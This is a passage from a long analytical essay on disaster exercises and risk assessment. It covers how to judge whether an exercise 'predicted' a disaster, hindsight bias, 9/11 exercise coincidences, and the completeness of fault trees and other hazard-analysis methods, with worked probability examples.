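The research literature has much the same problem. Williams, Nocera and Casteel (2008) found only nine studies that met the criteria for their systematic review, *The Effectiveness of Disaster Training for Health Care Workers*. They concluded that the evidence was too thin to tell whether a given kind of training improved knowledge and skills, which is easier to show than a better response to a disaster.

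A few researchers have gone back to participants after a real emergency. For *The Role of Emergency Preparedness Exercises in the Response to a Mass Casualty Terrorist Incident*, Skryabina and colleagues (2020) surveyed and interviewed health staff who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017. Those who had taken part in exercises reported feeling better prepared. The public inquiry into the bombing examined what the emergency services did. It found that the police duty officer became overloaded and failed to keep the other services informed, as had happened in an exercise a year earlier, and that fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena. The exercises may still have helped hospital staff, but a survey of how prepared they felt could not have revealed the problem with the duty officer.

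Measuring outcomes is hard because disasters are rare. Suppose 200 towns each face a serious flood once a century on average, and half of them hold regular exercises. Each group then has about one flood a year. Even if exercises cut the share of badly handled floods from 50 to 30 percent, a large effect, researchers would need about 93 floods in each group, or about 93 years of records, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. Towns that hold exercises are probably also richer and better organised, which would bias the comparison in their favour.

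Maternity units face emergencies often enough to compare outcomes before and after training. *Does Training in Obstetric Emergencies Improve Neonatal Outcome?* (Draycott et al., 2006) compared births at a Bristol hospital before and after the hospital made yearly training, including emergency drills, compulsory for maternity staff. The rate of babies with brain injury from lack of oxygen fell from 27.3 to 13.6 per 10,000 births. The study measured babies' health rather than staff opinions of the training, but other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the fall.

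Lenguerrand and colleagues (2020) ran a stronger test in Scotland, the THISTLE trial. They randomised the order in which twelve maternity units began a version of the same training, and found no effect on the share of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth. They also reported that the units found the training harder to set up locally than expected, so it is unclear whether the drills were ineffective or too few staff received them as intended.

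## How much credit a matching exercise deserves

Lee Sang-won, who helped lead South Korea's drill in December 2019, attributed its resemblance to the real outbreak to luck. Other organisers take more credit, and critics often treat a match as proof that officials knew what was coming. How much a match supports either claim depends on how many other scenarios the same people had produced and how closely a scenario must resemble a disaster to count as a match. Journalists seldom report the number of scenarios, because they start from the disaster and look for an exercise that resembles it.

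### The arithmetic of a match

Suppose that each exercise has a 2 percent chance of resembling some later disaster by luck alone. The chance of at least one match among 10 independent exercises is:

1 − 0.98^10 = 0.18

Among 200 exercises, the chance of at least one match is 98 percent. An agency with a large enough programme will almost certainly have a match to point to, even if its planners have no foresight.

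Now suppose that skilled planners would have a 6 percent chance per exercise. The last column divides their chance of at least one match by the chance for planners who are merely lucky:

| Exercises | At least one match by luck | At least one match with skill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 18% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 50 | 64% | 95% | 1.5 |
| 200 | 98% | almost 100% | 1.02 |

The ratio measures how far a match should change someone's mind. A reader who thinks that one planning team in five is skilled starts with odds of 1 to 4. A match among 10 exercises raises the odds to 2.5 to 4, a probability of about 39 percent. A match among 200 leaves the probability almost unchanged, at about 20 percent.

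A full count of matches is much more informative. In 200 exercises, lucky planners should average 4 matches and skilled ones 12. If an agency has only one match in 200, the evidence favours luck over skill by about 1,300 to 1, though a newspaper could still present that match as foresight. On these assumptions, the evidence favours skill only if there are eight or more matches.

A loose definition of a match weakens the evidence as much as a long list of exercises does. Suppose a vaguer rule raises the chance that any one exercise matches to 20 percent for lucky planners and 24 percent for skilled ones. The chance of at least one match among 10 exercises is then about 89 percent for lucky planners and 94 percent for skilled ones, and the ratio drops to 1.05.

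The calculation treats exercises as independent, but real ones often aren't. If planners draw 200 scenarios from the same risk assessment, all of them will share its omissions. Ten versions of one hijacking are closer to one scenario than to ten, so the effective denominator can be much smaller than the number of exercises.

### Counting real exercises

Before the 9/11 Commission's staff visited NORAD's headquarters, Miles Kara compiled a working list of the command's exercises that involved a hijacking. *Questions for Miles Kara on NORAD (and Other) Exercises* (Larson, 2009), an open letter pressing Kara for more detail, describes part of the list. Larson, who had been scanning the Commission's records and putting them online, added in a later exchange on Kara's site, *9-11*, that the list went back to October 1998 and included eight hijackings that began in the United States.

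Kara's list covers only exercises with a hijacking, so it doesn't show what share of all NORAD exercises had one. The share was probably high, since Kara recalls that exercise scenarios generally included a hijacking as one event among others. In Jones's history, a technician recalls weekly hijacking practice in 1993. If that had continued until September 2001, his sector would have held about 450 sessions. This figure relies on one man's memory and assumes the practice continued, but even a tenth as many sessions would make some sort of match very likely.

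The definition matters just as much. These are four ways to count matches in Vigilant Guardian, the exercise NORAD was running that September:

| What counts as a match | Matches |
|---|---|
| Any hijacking, on Kara's list for 6 to 10 September | 9 |
| Any hijacking, in the north-eastern sector's recordings | 1 |
| A terrorist attack on an airliner, in the same recordings | 1 |
| Terrorists hijacking an airliner to crash it, in the same recordings | 0 |

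The first figure comes from Larson's description and the others from Kara's review of the recordings. The figures differ partly because the recordings cover only one sector. The third row is the bomb on the flight from London, which involved no hijacking. Someone who wants to praise or accuse NORAD can cite the nine. Kara's verdict in *9-11* that the sector practised no relevant scenarios relies on a rule close to the one in the last row.

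NORAD deserves almost no credit for having rehearsed a hijacking, because its staff rehearsed hijackings all the time. It deserves more for drills in which the plane was a weapon. Larson mentions one in which a suicide pilot takes off from Clearwater, Florida, to crash into NORAD's own south-eastern sector headquarters. He also found at least three exercises on the list that included a shootdown, although the manager who designed NORAD's joint exercises had told the Commission's staff that NORAD's simulated hijackings always ended peacefully. Even people who ran an exercise programme can misremember what was in it, which is a good reason to prefer written lists to their recollections.

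The US government held four national exercises called TOPOFF, short for "top officials", between 2000 and 2007. They simulated attacks with plague, mustard gas and radioactive bombs. None of those attacks has happened in the United States since. But if any biological attack counts as a match, the plague release in the May 2000 exercise matches the anthrax letters that killed five people the following year.

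The US Naval War College has a longer record. Michael Vlahos, in *The Blue Sword* (1980), counts well over a hundred campaign games against Japan between the two world wars. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said that so many people had played the war in so many ways that nothing in it surprised him except the kamikaze attacks. His remark is high praise for the games as training but much weaker evidence of prediction, because the games ended in so many different ways that no one could have known from them which ending to expect.

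A fair count of pandemic exercises should include every one that could have become famous for matching a later pandemic. Event 201 became famous because it matched, and if a different institute had rehearsed a coronavirus in autumn 2019, people would now be discussing that exercise instead. Some of the people behind Event 201 had also helped to run Dark Winter in 2001 and Atlantic Storm in 2005, both about smallpox, and Clade X in 2018, about an engineered virus. One coronavirus in four exercises is a respectable record, but it leaves out the exercises that other institutes ran. The World Health Organization's published record of exercises reported by its member states would be a place to start, although reporting is voluntary.

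### Signals and noise

A warning that came true should also be judged against all the other warnings of the time. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished between signals, which are evidence of a particular danger, and noise, which is irrelevant or contradictory evidence. American officials had plenty of signals before the Japanese attack in December 1941, but they also had evidence pointing to South-East Asia, Siberia and the Panama Canal. She argued that this excess of material misled them more than any shortage. In a passage that the 9/11 Commission quotes, she describes a signal before the event as "pregnant with conflicting meanings".

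Richard Clarke made a similar argument about terrorism. He told the Commission that there were tens of thousands of warnings, and probably hundreds of thousands. Among them were two reports from 1998 that no one could corroborate. According to one, a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. The other described a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city.

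Clarke's figure is a rough guess by someone whose own performance was under examination, but its order of magnitude is enough to show that finding a relevant warning afterwards proves very little. The Commission gives the titles of nine articles written for senior officials' morning briefings between 1998 and 2001. "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in the US" became notorious, but few people remember the ones about anti-aircraft missiles, a hostage plot or attacks during the holidays.

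Loose matching is also a problem with intelligence estimates. One from July 1995 predicted terrorist attacks in the United States and named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street, power grids, sports arenas and civil aviation as vulnerable. The Commission rightly calls it an excellent summary of the emerging danger. But a list that long would have matched many possible attacks, so the fact that it covered the 2001 attacks is weak evidence that the analysts could have predicted them specifically.

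Noise is a limited excuse, though. Nobody labels a warning as noise when it arrives, and some reports that turned out to be wrong deserved a response at the time. An agency can also reduce the noise by checking sources, grouping similar reports and looking for further evidence. The intelligence agencies already had methods for this but seldom applied them to al-Qaeda.

### How hindsight changes the estimate

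Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist, tested whether knowing an outcome changes how likely people think it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), he gave students a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome. Each of the other four groups read that a different outcome had occurred. All five then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the events in the account.

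Students who were not told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34 percent and of a Gurkha victory at about 21 percent. Those told that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57 percent, and those told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38 percent. The same facts made either outcome seem more likely to students who had been told it happened. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and most of the effect remained.

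People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, in *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975), had students estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, such as a meeting with Mao. Later they asked the students to recall those estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. An official who tells an inquiry that he always expected a pandemic may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

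Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested a situation closer to a disaster inquiry in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Their participants considered whether a city should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge through the winter, in case debris blocked the river and caused a flood. The precaution was worthwhile if the chance of a flood exceeded 10 percent. Only 24 percent of participants who judged the decision in advance wanted the operator, but 57 percent of those told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not having one. Warning participants about hindsight made little difference.

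These are strong results from artificial tasks, and the average effect is smaller. *The Hindsight Bias* (1991), by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of only 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely. Some adjustment is also reasonable, because an event that happens was probably a little more likely than one that doesn't. The mistake is to assume that people could have known this beforehand. An inquiry can guard against this mistake by relying on documents dated before the disaster, as Hallett partly did, and by asking for those containing different predictions.

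### From "they knew" to "they planned it"

People who say that officials knew of a disaster in advance, or that they staged it, usually start from the same match between an exercise and the disaster. The 2004 press report on NORAD's drills, which OODA Loop relays, was a fair reply to the White House, but a reader might easily conclude from it that NORAD had expected the attack. Others went further and argued that the drills were part of the plot.

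In both cases, the missing step is to ask how likely the match would have been anyway. An exercise is evidence of a plot only if it would be more likely with a plot than without one. NORAD would have practised hijackings in September 2001 in either case, so the two likelihoods are nearly equal and the match is almost no evidence of a plot. The simulated hijacking that its north-eastern sector had scheduled for 11 September was a traditional one, in which the hijackers land on "a Cuba-like island" and seek asylum, according to a Vanity Fair article that Larson quotes.

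The National Reconnaissance Office, the American spy satellite agency, offers a more striking coincidence. It had scheduled an exercise for 11 September 2001 about a plane crashing into its headquarters. Kara investigated this for the Commission and explains that the building lies under one of the flight paths of Dulles airport, so the agency had long worried about an accident. It cancelled the exercise. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 25 government offices near airports each rehearse a plane crash once a year, on one of 250 working days. The chance that at least one of them has picked any given day is:

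1 − (249/250)^25 = 0.095

So a coincidence like this would happen on nearly one working day in ten. People notice it only when a plane really crashes.

Larson asks who rescheduled another military exercise from October to that week, and why Osama bin Laden's picture was on the cover of an exercise proposal. The first question is reasonable, and an official could answer it from a calendar. The second has a fairly ordinary answer. American prosecutors had already charged bin Laden with the 1998 embassy bombings, so he was an obvious choice for the enemy in an exercise. The World Trade Center was also a natural target for a drill because terrorists had bombed it in 1993. Details that planners had no ordinary reason to choose, such as the numbers of the four hijacked flights, would be much better evidence of foreknowledge.

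The same test applies to blame. A careful government and a careless one would both probably have had a paper about suicide hijackings somewhere in their files, so the paper alone does not show whether a government was careless. What officials did after reading it is better evidence of that.

### The cases that go missing

Other biases make exercises look worse than they are. When preparation works, there may be no disaster to investigate. Suppose that twenty serious hazards strike a country and its planners had rehearsed ten of them. In six of those ten cases, the preparations prevent a disaster. Historians then find fourteen disasters, of which planners had rehearsed four, or 29 percent, even though they had rehearsed 50 percent of the hazards. Every rehearsal on the historians' list also seems to have been useless, because the list omits the six successful ones.

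The missing successes are hard to identify. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting computer dates before 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong. Many of the engineers believe they prevented serious failures. Sceptics reply that countries which did much less work also had few problems. Both may be partly right, but the argument is hard to settle without a comparable group of computers that nobody fixed. The Onagawa nuclear plant is a clearer case, because the tsunami arrived and people could compare its height with that of the buildings.

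Disasters that nobody rehearsed also drop out of the comparison, because a reporter who searches for a matching exercise and finds none usually has no story. In March 2010 the British government published a new edition of its National Risk Register, with no entry for volcanic ash. The following month, an eruption in Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace for six days. The omission is visible only because the government had published its list before the eruption. Officials added volcanic eruptions to the next edition, in 2012.

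The record leaves out averted disasters, which makes planning look worse than it was, and disasters that nobody rehearsed, which makes it look better. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

### Does an exercise need to predict anything?

Organisers who don't claim to predict disasters can reply that an exercise's value doesn't depend on whether it matches a later one. A fire drill is useful even if the building never burns. The South Korean experts would have needed their testing procedure whichever virus came. The maternity drills in Bristol covered emergencies that every large hospital sees, so predicting them was not difficult.

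This is right about exercises whose lessons carry over from one event to another. It also means that the organisers should get credit for what the exercise changed, not for its resemblance to a later disaster. If they never aimed for that resemblance, it doesn't count as a success, just as its absence wouldn't have counted as a failure.

Prediction matters more when planners use a scenario to decide what to buy or build. Britain's planners bought antivirals for influenza, and TEPCO set the height of its pumps from an expected wave. The quality of such forecasts affects how well the public is protected, so an agency that is no better than chance at choosing scenarios should probably spread its money across more of them.

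### What fair scoring would require

A fair score needs a list of scenarios written before the events. Each entry should give the hazard, its severity, the place and the period covered. An agency that keeps its scenarios secret could publish a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code calculated from the text, and release the text later so that anyone could check it for changes. A separate column should list the scenarios that planners considered and rejected, so that they cannot later claim these as successes.

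The rules for a match also have to be set before the event. The fifteen national planning scenarios that the US Homeland Security Council drew up in the mid-2000s included a bombing at a sports arena and an influenza pandemic. Whether the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 matches the arena scenario, or COVID-19 matches the pandemic one, depends on which features of the scenario one considers important. Someone who decides this after the event will be tempted to favour the planners or to fault them. A rule might require the same type of hazard, a severity between half and double that of the real event, and a similar warning time. Judges could then compare scenarios with events without knowing which agency wrote each scenario or whether it was real or a decoy.

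Scorers must count as misses both the scenarios that did not happen and the disasters that were not on the list. The American list had no oil spill, so Deepwater Horizon would count as a miss. The disasters should come from an independent source, such as EM-DAT, an international database with fixed criteria for inclusion. For natural hazards, it would be better to count the storms and earthquakes themselves, whether or not they did much damage, so that places like Onagawa stay in the record. Scorers should also test whether the planners' list does better than a simple one, such as a list that just repeats the disasters of the past thirty years.

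Britain already has part of this. The 2023 edition of its risk register lists 89 risks and gives each a likelihood band. If twenty entries each have a 5 to 25 percent chance of happening in the period, between one and five of them should happen on average, and anyone can check. But the register lacks agreed rules for deciding when an entry has happened.

Even with good rules, a single agency would take a long time to run enough exercises to judge its planners. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, the difference between planners with a 6 percent chance of a match per exercise and those with a 2 percent chance, researchers would need about 375 exercises in each group. They would have to combine results from many agencies or countries. A published list is useful well before then, because the first event missing from it can reveal a gap, as the volcanic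 ash did within weeks.

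## Judging completeness by structure: trees, checklists and a category for the rest

British officials noticed a gap in their risk register only after the ash cloud of April 2010 had closed the airports. Safety engineers have tried for decades to find such gaps in advance by dividing everything that could go wrong into categories that leave nothing out. This does much more to ensure that the categories are complete than that anyone has thought of the causes that belong in them.

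### Risk as a list of scenarios

Risk analysts often start from a definition by Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. It consists of three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? A scenario (s), its probability (p) and its damage (x) form a "triplet", and the risk is the set of all the triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

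Kaplan and Garrick preferred this definition to the common practice of multiplying probability by damage, which gives the same result for one certain death as for a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths. Their definition is still in use, for example by Paté-Cornell (2025) in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*.

The definition only works if the set is complete. Kaplan and Garrick imagined a critic of the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 estimate of accident risks at nuclear plants. The critic complains that the list of possible accidents is infinite, so every analysis leaves some out, and he worries about those.

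One of their two replies was that whatever people build instead of reactors also needs a risk analysis, which will also be incomplete. This is true, but the gaps need not be equally large. In 1981 engineers had run coal plants for about a century and commercial reactors for about 25 years, so they probably had more left to discover about reactors.

Their other reply was to add one more entry to the list, number N + 1, for every scenario that the list leaves out. With this residual category, the list is complete by definition. Kaplan and Garrick conceded that this looks like a trick. They argued that it still helps, because it turns a vague worry into a question on which people can collect evidence, namely what probability the extra entry should have. (The entry needs a figure for damage as well, which may be even harder to estimate.)

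Decades later, Garrick still named incompleteness as the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

### What each method can guarantee

A fault tree starts from a failure, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The top event in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* is a fire protection system that does not respond to a fire. Analysts split each failure into its possible causes until they reach individual components. An event tree runs forwards from a first mishap, with a question at each fork, such as whether the alarm works. Each fork covers every possible answer, because the alarm either works or doesn't, but analysts can still leave questions out of the tree.

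Bjerga, Aven and Flage (2018), in *Knowledge in Risk Assessment and Management*, give the example of a Norwegian fjord with a hamlet of 50 people. A rockslide may or may not happen, it may or may not cause a wave, and the warning system may or may not work. If there is a wave, two people die with a warning and 40 without one. These branches cover every combination of the three events, but they leave out a rockslide at night, a cruise ship in the fjord, and an underwater landslide that causes a wave without a rockslide.

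Chemical companies often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers at the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team divides the plant's drawings into sections. For each section, it combines a short list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For "reverse flow", the team asks what could make the liquid run backwards. With 40 sections, five quantities and seven guide words, there are 1,400 combinations, though many make no sense. The team can guarantee that it has considered every deviation of this kind on the drawings, but not that it has thought of the right cause for each. Because it takes deviations one at a time, it can also easily miss an accident that needs two of them.

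Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, designed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every component may work as intended. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including managers and software. Then they check four ways in which each control action could be unsafe: 

- nobody takes it when it is needed
- someone takes it when it is dangerous
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
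- it stops too soon or goes on too long

STPA covers every action in its diagram, but not a controller who is missing from it. A diagram of American air defence in 2001 could easily have left out the telephone calls from Boston that bypassed the official chain of command.

People who plan underground stores for nuclear waste have to consider many thousands of years, so they use long lists of features, events and processes. A clay barrier is a feature, an earthquake is an event, and corrosion is a process. Planners either include each entry in their models or record a reason for leaving it out, which outsiders can check. The lists cover single factors, but factors can also act together, and a hundred of them form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2017) report that Finland's nuclear regulator found that the scenario methods for the planned store at Olkiluoto might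 lack "comprehensiveness", because they did not necessarily cover all the ways the factors could affect the store.

In Anticipatory Failure Determination, which Aven and Zio describe in another chapter of the same book, analysts ask how they would cause a particular failure if they wanted to. This resembles the first of the 9/11 Commission's four steps, which is to think about how an enemy might attack. Analysts can find causes this way that they wouldn't find with a checklist, but the technique doesn't guarantee coverage.

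### A complete tree with a closed valve

Suppose that a warehouse has sprinklers, fed from one tank by an electric pump and a diesel pump. The top event is that a fire starts and no water reaches it. The safety team splits this into three branches:

| Branch | Causes the team listed | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing detects the fire | Dead detector, broken cable | 1 in 200 |
| The fire is detected, but neither pump delivers water | Both pumps break down (1 in 100 each) | 1 in 10,000 |
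| A pump delivers water, but it doesn't reach the fire | Broken pipe, blocked sprinkler heads | 1 in 500 |

The split is exhaustive, since any fire that gets no water must belong to one of the branches. The chance of the top event is:

1 − (0.995 × 0.9999 × 0.998) = 0.007

But both pumps draw their water through a single valve on the tank, which a plumber sometimes closes for repairs and forgets to reopen. If the valve is closed during one fire in 50, the chance of failure in the second branch rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50, and the chance of the top event nearly quadruples, to 2.7 percent. The tree looks the same as before. Logically, it always included the closed valve, but nobody on the team had thought of it, so they multiplied the two pumps' failure rates as if nothing could disable both.

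Britain divided epidemics into two categories, influenza and anything new that was not influenza. These were exhaustive in the same way, but officials had not allowed for anything as large as COVID-19 in the second category.

### The car that won't start

Omissions from a fault tree would matter less if the people using it noticed them. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people do, using a tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches, each with examples, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups got trees with three branches removed. Anyone who noticed the omission should have counted those failures under "all other problems".

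| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | removed |
| Starting system | 20 | removed | 36 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14 | removed | 34 |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | removed |
| Vandalism | 5 | removed | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| All other problems, if people had noticed | | 47 | 61 |

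The group that saw the full tree attributed 53 of every 100 failures to the branches missing from the second pruned tree. Students who saw the pruned tree added only 15 of those 53 to the residual category and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Asking students directly to consider how complete the tree was improved their estimates only partly. Garage mechanics did better than students but still added only about half of what they should have to the residual category.

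Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two, while adding detail made little difference. So an analyst can change how people judge a risk by redrawing the tree, without adding any facts.

The students may have reasonably assumed that an expert who gave them a printed diagram had not left out the battery. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate this explanation from two others: that people can't think of the missing causes, and that they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to. The remedy depends on the explanation, because a reader who trusts the diagram too much needs a warning, while one who can't think of the missing causes needs a colleague who can. In either case, asking reviewers whether a draft tree looks complete is a weak check. Having them draw their own tree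 first and then comparing the two is probably better.

### Comparing analyses with each other and with accidents

Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, point out that different methods for identifying scenarios can produce different sets for the same problem. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied STPA and an older method, which goes through components one by one, to a car's collision-avoidance system. Both found most types of hazard, but the older method found more component failures and STPA found more software errors. A team that uses one method therefore can't treat its list as complete, even if it followed every step.

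Different teams also disagree when they analyse the same plant. Aven and Zio expect large differences when teams choose their own methods and data, and cite a 2002 benchmark exercise as an illustration. In one of their examples, analysts of a liquefied natural gas terminal assumed that if a passing ship hit a tanker at the quay, sparks would ignite the escaping gas at once. If that is wrong, the gas could drift towards people before it catches fire. A tree with branches for immediate, delayed and no ignition would be exhaustive, but the assumption gives delayed ignition and no ignition a probability of zero.

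Comparing an analysis with what later goes wrong is a harder test. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, examined how complete a risk analysis procedure was during the construction and operation of a chemical plant. He argued that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated. This aim is more modest than a complete list and more useful for deciding where to look next.

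NASA made a much larger comparison for the Space Shuttle. Its chart, reproduced in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018), shows the risk that analysts had identified at each stage of the programme alongside the total risk, estimated afterwards from experience. Early on, the analysts had found only a small fraction of the total. They tended to miss organisational problems and unintended interactions between parts, such as when foam from the fuel tank punctured *Columbia*'s wing. Although the total is an estimate, the loss of two shuttles in 135 flights makes it hard to dispute that the early figures were too low.

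### Was Three Mile Island on the list?

The best-known comparison is between the Reactor Safety Study and the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, less than four years after the study was published. The pumps that normally supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left valves closed on both of their lines, and operators took eight minutes to notice. Meanwhile, a relief valve had opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. Misled by an instrument reading, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

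The study had covered much of this. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and his team had included relief valves that fail to close again, and had found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the giant pipe break that regulators concentrated on. The presidential commission on the accident concluded from the study's own figures that an accident like this one should have been expected within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had operated.

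The commission was presumably counting leaks of this kind, not melted cores. Rasmussen's team had estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which gives a 2 percent chance of at least one in 400 reactor-years. One accident can't prove such an estimate wrong, but it is a reason to check whether the estimate left something out.

The team's trees included operators who forget a step or do it badly, but mostly left out people who misunderstand what is happening and switch off equipment that works. The team had also analysed only two reactors, neither made by the manufacturer of Three Mile Island's. So the answer depends on how closely one defines the scenario, as it did for NORAD's hijackings. The list included the stuck valve but not the operators' reason for reducing the cooling. STPA's question about an action that stops too soon would have pointed towards that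 reason, although this is easy to say about a method that came decades later.

Acting on the study's finding about small leaks could still have prevented the accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and operators there also reduced the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos recommending clearer instructions for operators, but these did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

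### Completeness uncertainty

Nuclear regulators call doubts about what an analysis leaves out "completeness uncertainty". The term covers both sources of risk that analysts know about but leave out and those that nobody has thought of. Analysts leave out a known source because it is outside the scope, they think it negligible, they have no accepted method for it, or they lack time and money. The effects of ageing equipment and poor management are typical examples of these known omissions.

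The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, as Bjerga and colleagues describe it, treats known and unknown omissions separately. For a known omission, analysts estimate how much it could matter, often with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and add it to the model if it is significant. For unknown omissions, the guidance recommends safety margins, several independent layers of protection, and monitoring of how the plant performs. These measures suit unknown omissions because they don't require analysts to list them.

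Bjerga and colleagues consider the term obsolete. They argue that analysts can complete any list by adding "other", which leaves only ordinary doubt about how far a model's prediction will differ from what happens. In the fjord, if the model predicts two deaths but 30 fishermen also drown, the error is 30. They recommend that analysts list every source of risk they know, however unlikely, have at least one other person review the list, and only then add "other".

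Bjerga and colleagues' argument about the term "other" is less convincing than their advice. Adding it to the list gives people in the fjord no new information, and they accept that an actual event may still fall outside the named entries. But they are right that a low probability is not enough reason to drop a scenario. Fishing boats might be in the fjord on only one day a year, so a wave is very unlikely to hit them. Bjerga and colleagues include the boats anyway, because leaving them out would cause a large error that is easy to correct. Ice on the escape route is far more common, but they expect it to cause at most one extra death, so they leave it in "other".

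They also change the tree's starting point from "rockslide" to "wave", so that it covers underwater landslides and any other cause. The American rule on loss of power, adopted after Fukushima, also applies whatever the cause. Starting from the dangerous condition may be the most useful structural method for handling causes nobody has imagined. It works when many causes lead to the same condition, but not when an unimagined event creates a new condition.

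### Can the residual category have a probability?

Kaplan and Garrick thought that it could. Their evidence was that no scenario of the unlisted kind had happened yet, since otherwise it would be on the list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this is worth. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that unlisted accidents happen once in 100 reactor-years or once in 10,000. After 400 reactor-years without one, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 percent to:

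0.99^400 ÷ (0.99^400 + 0.9999^400) = 0.02

If the higher rate were once in 1,000 years, the same record would reduce its probability only to 41 percent. A clean record is good evidence against frequent surprises but weak evidence against the rare ones that people worry about at a nuclear plant.

Analysts also move each surprise to the named part of the list after it happens, so the residual category never shows any accidents. A plant could have a surprise every decade and still report that no unlisted accident had ever happened. Counting how often analysts have had to add to the list would be fairer, and is a step towards estimating the missing scenarios statistically.

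Everett and Dezfuli start from the whole system instead. They add an "unknown causes" entry to each level of a fault tree and work out its probability by subtraction. If P(T) is the total chance of failure and P(K) the chance from known causes, and the two kinds of cause are independent, the chance from unknown causes is:

P(U) = (P(T) − P(K)) ÷ (1 − P(K))

They take the total from experience with similar systems. Launch rockets have historically failed at least once in about 200 launches, so they consider it unlikely that a new design would do better than 1 in 500. Suppose the fault tree for a new rocket gives 1 in 2,000, but experience suggests 1 in 200:

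P(U) = (0.005 − 0.0005) ÷ (1 − 0.0005) = 0.0045

About 90 percent of the risk then comes from causes that nobody has named. A buyer who saw only the fault tree would think the rocket was ten times safer than its predecessors. The method also lowers the estimated risk after successful flights, which make a large unknown risk less likely but hardly change the estimate from an ordinary fault tree.

The weakness is that the result can be no better than the judgement used to set the total. Everett and Dezfuli reply that anyone with no view of the total has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. But the first people to build a new kind of machine can have good reason to expect surprises without knowing how many.

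G. L. S. Shackle, a British economist, rejected the whole approach. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) sets out Shackle's argument and applies it to Kaplan and Garrick. Probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so an analyst who adds a residual category has to reserve a share for it without knowing what it contains. If the share is too small, new scenarios will use it up, and the analyst must then lower the probabilities of those already named, although nothing about them has changed. Derbyshire adds that people tend to reserve too little, much as the students did with the car.

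Shackle proposed measuring disbelief instead. People rate how surprised they would be by each outcome, from not at all to utterly astonished. The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so planners can add a new scenario without having to change the other ratings. They can also say that an unlisted event would be no surprise without claiming to know its probability.

Derbyshire supports the argument with an example from other researchers. Someone drawing balls from an urn believes it holds only red and black ones, then draws a yellow one. She had given yellow a probability of zero, and updating by Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability of zero. But this example supports having a residual category. If she had reserved 5 percent for "some other colour", the yellow ball would have raised that figure, though she would still have had to decide how much to keep for colours she hadn't seen,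 such as green.

The objection is strongest against a single precise probability. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) also doubt that probabilities can adequately reflect what people know about rare catastrophes, and discuss alternatives such as giving a range. But potential surprise doesn't tell a regulator how much to spend. Two reactor designs might get the same rating because an unlisted accident in either would surprise nobody, even if reactors of one design have run for thousands of years in total and the other has never been built. A regulator choosing between them needs to express that difference, and a rough probability range does so better.

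## Judging completeness by counting: estimating the scenarios nobody has listed

A regulator who needs a rough probability for unlisted accidents can sometimes get one by counting. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake, or how many beetle species live in a forest, by catching some and recording how often the same animal or species turns up again. Engineers have borrowed these methods for software faults and traffic situations. Planners could also use them for disaster scenarios, but the methods' assumptions often fail there.

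### Two teams and their overlap

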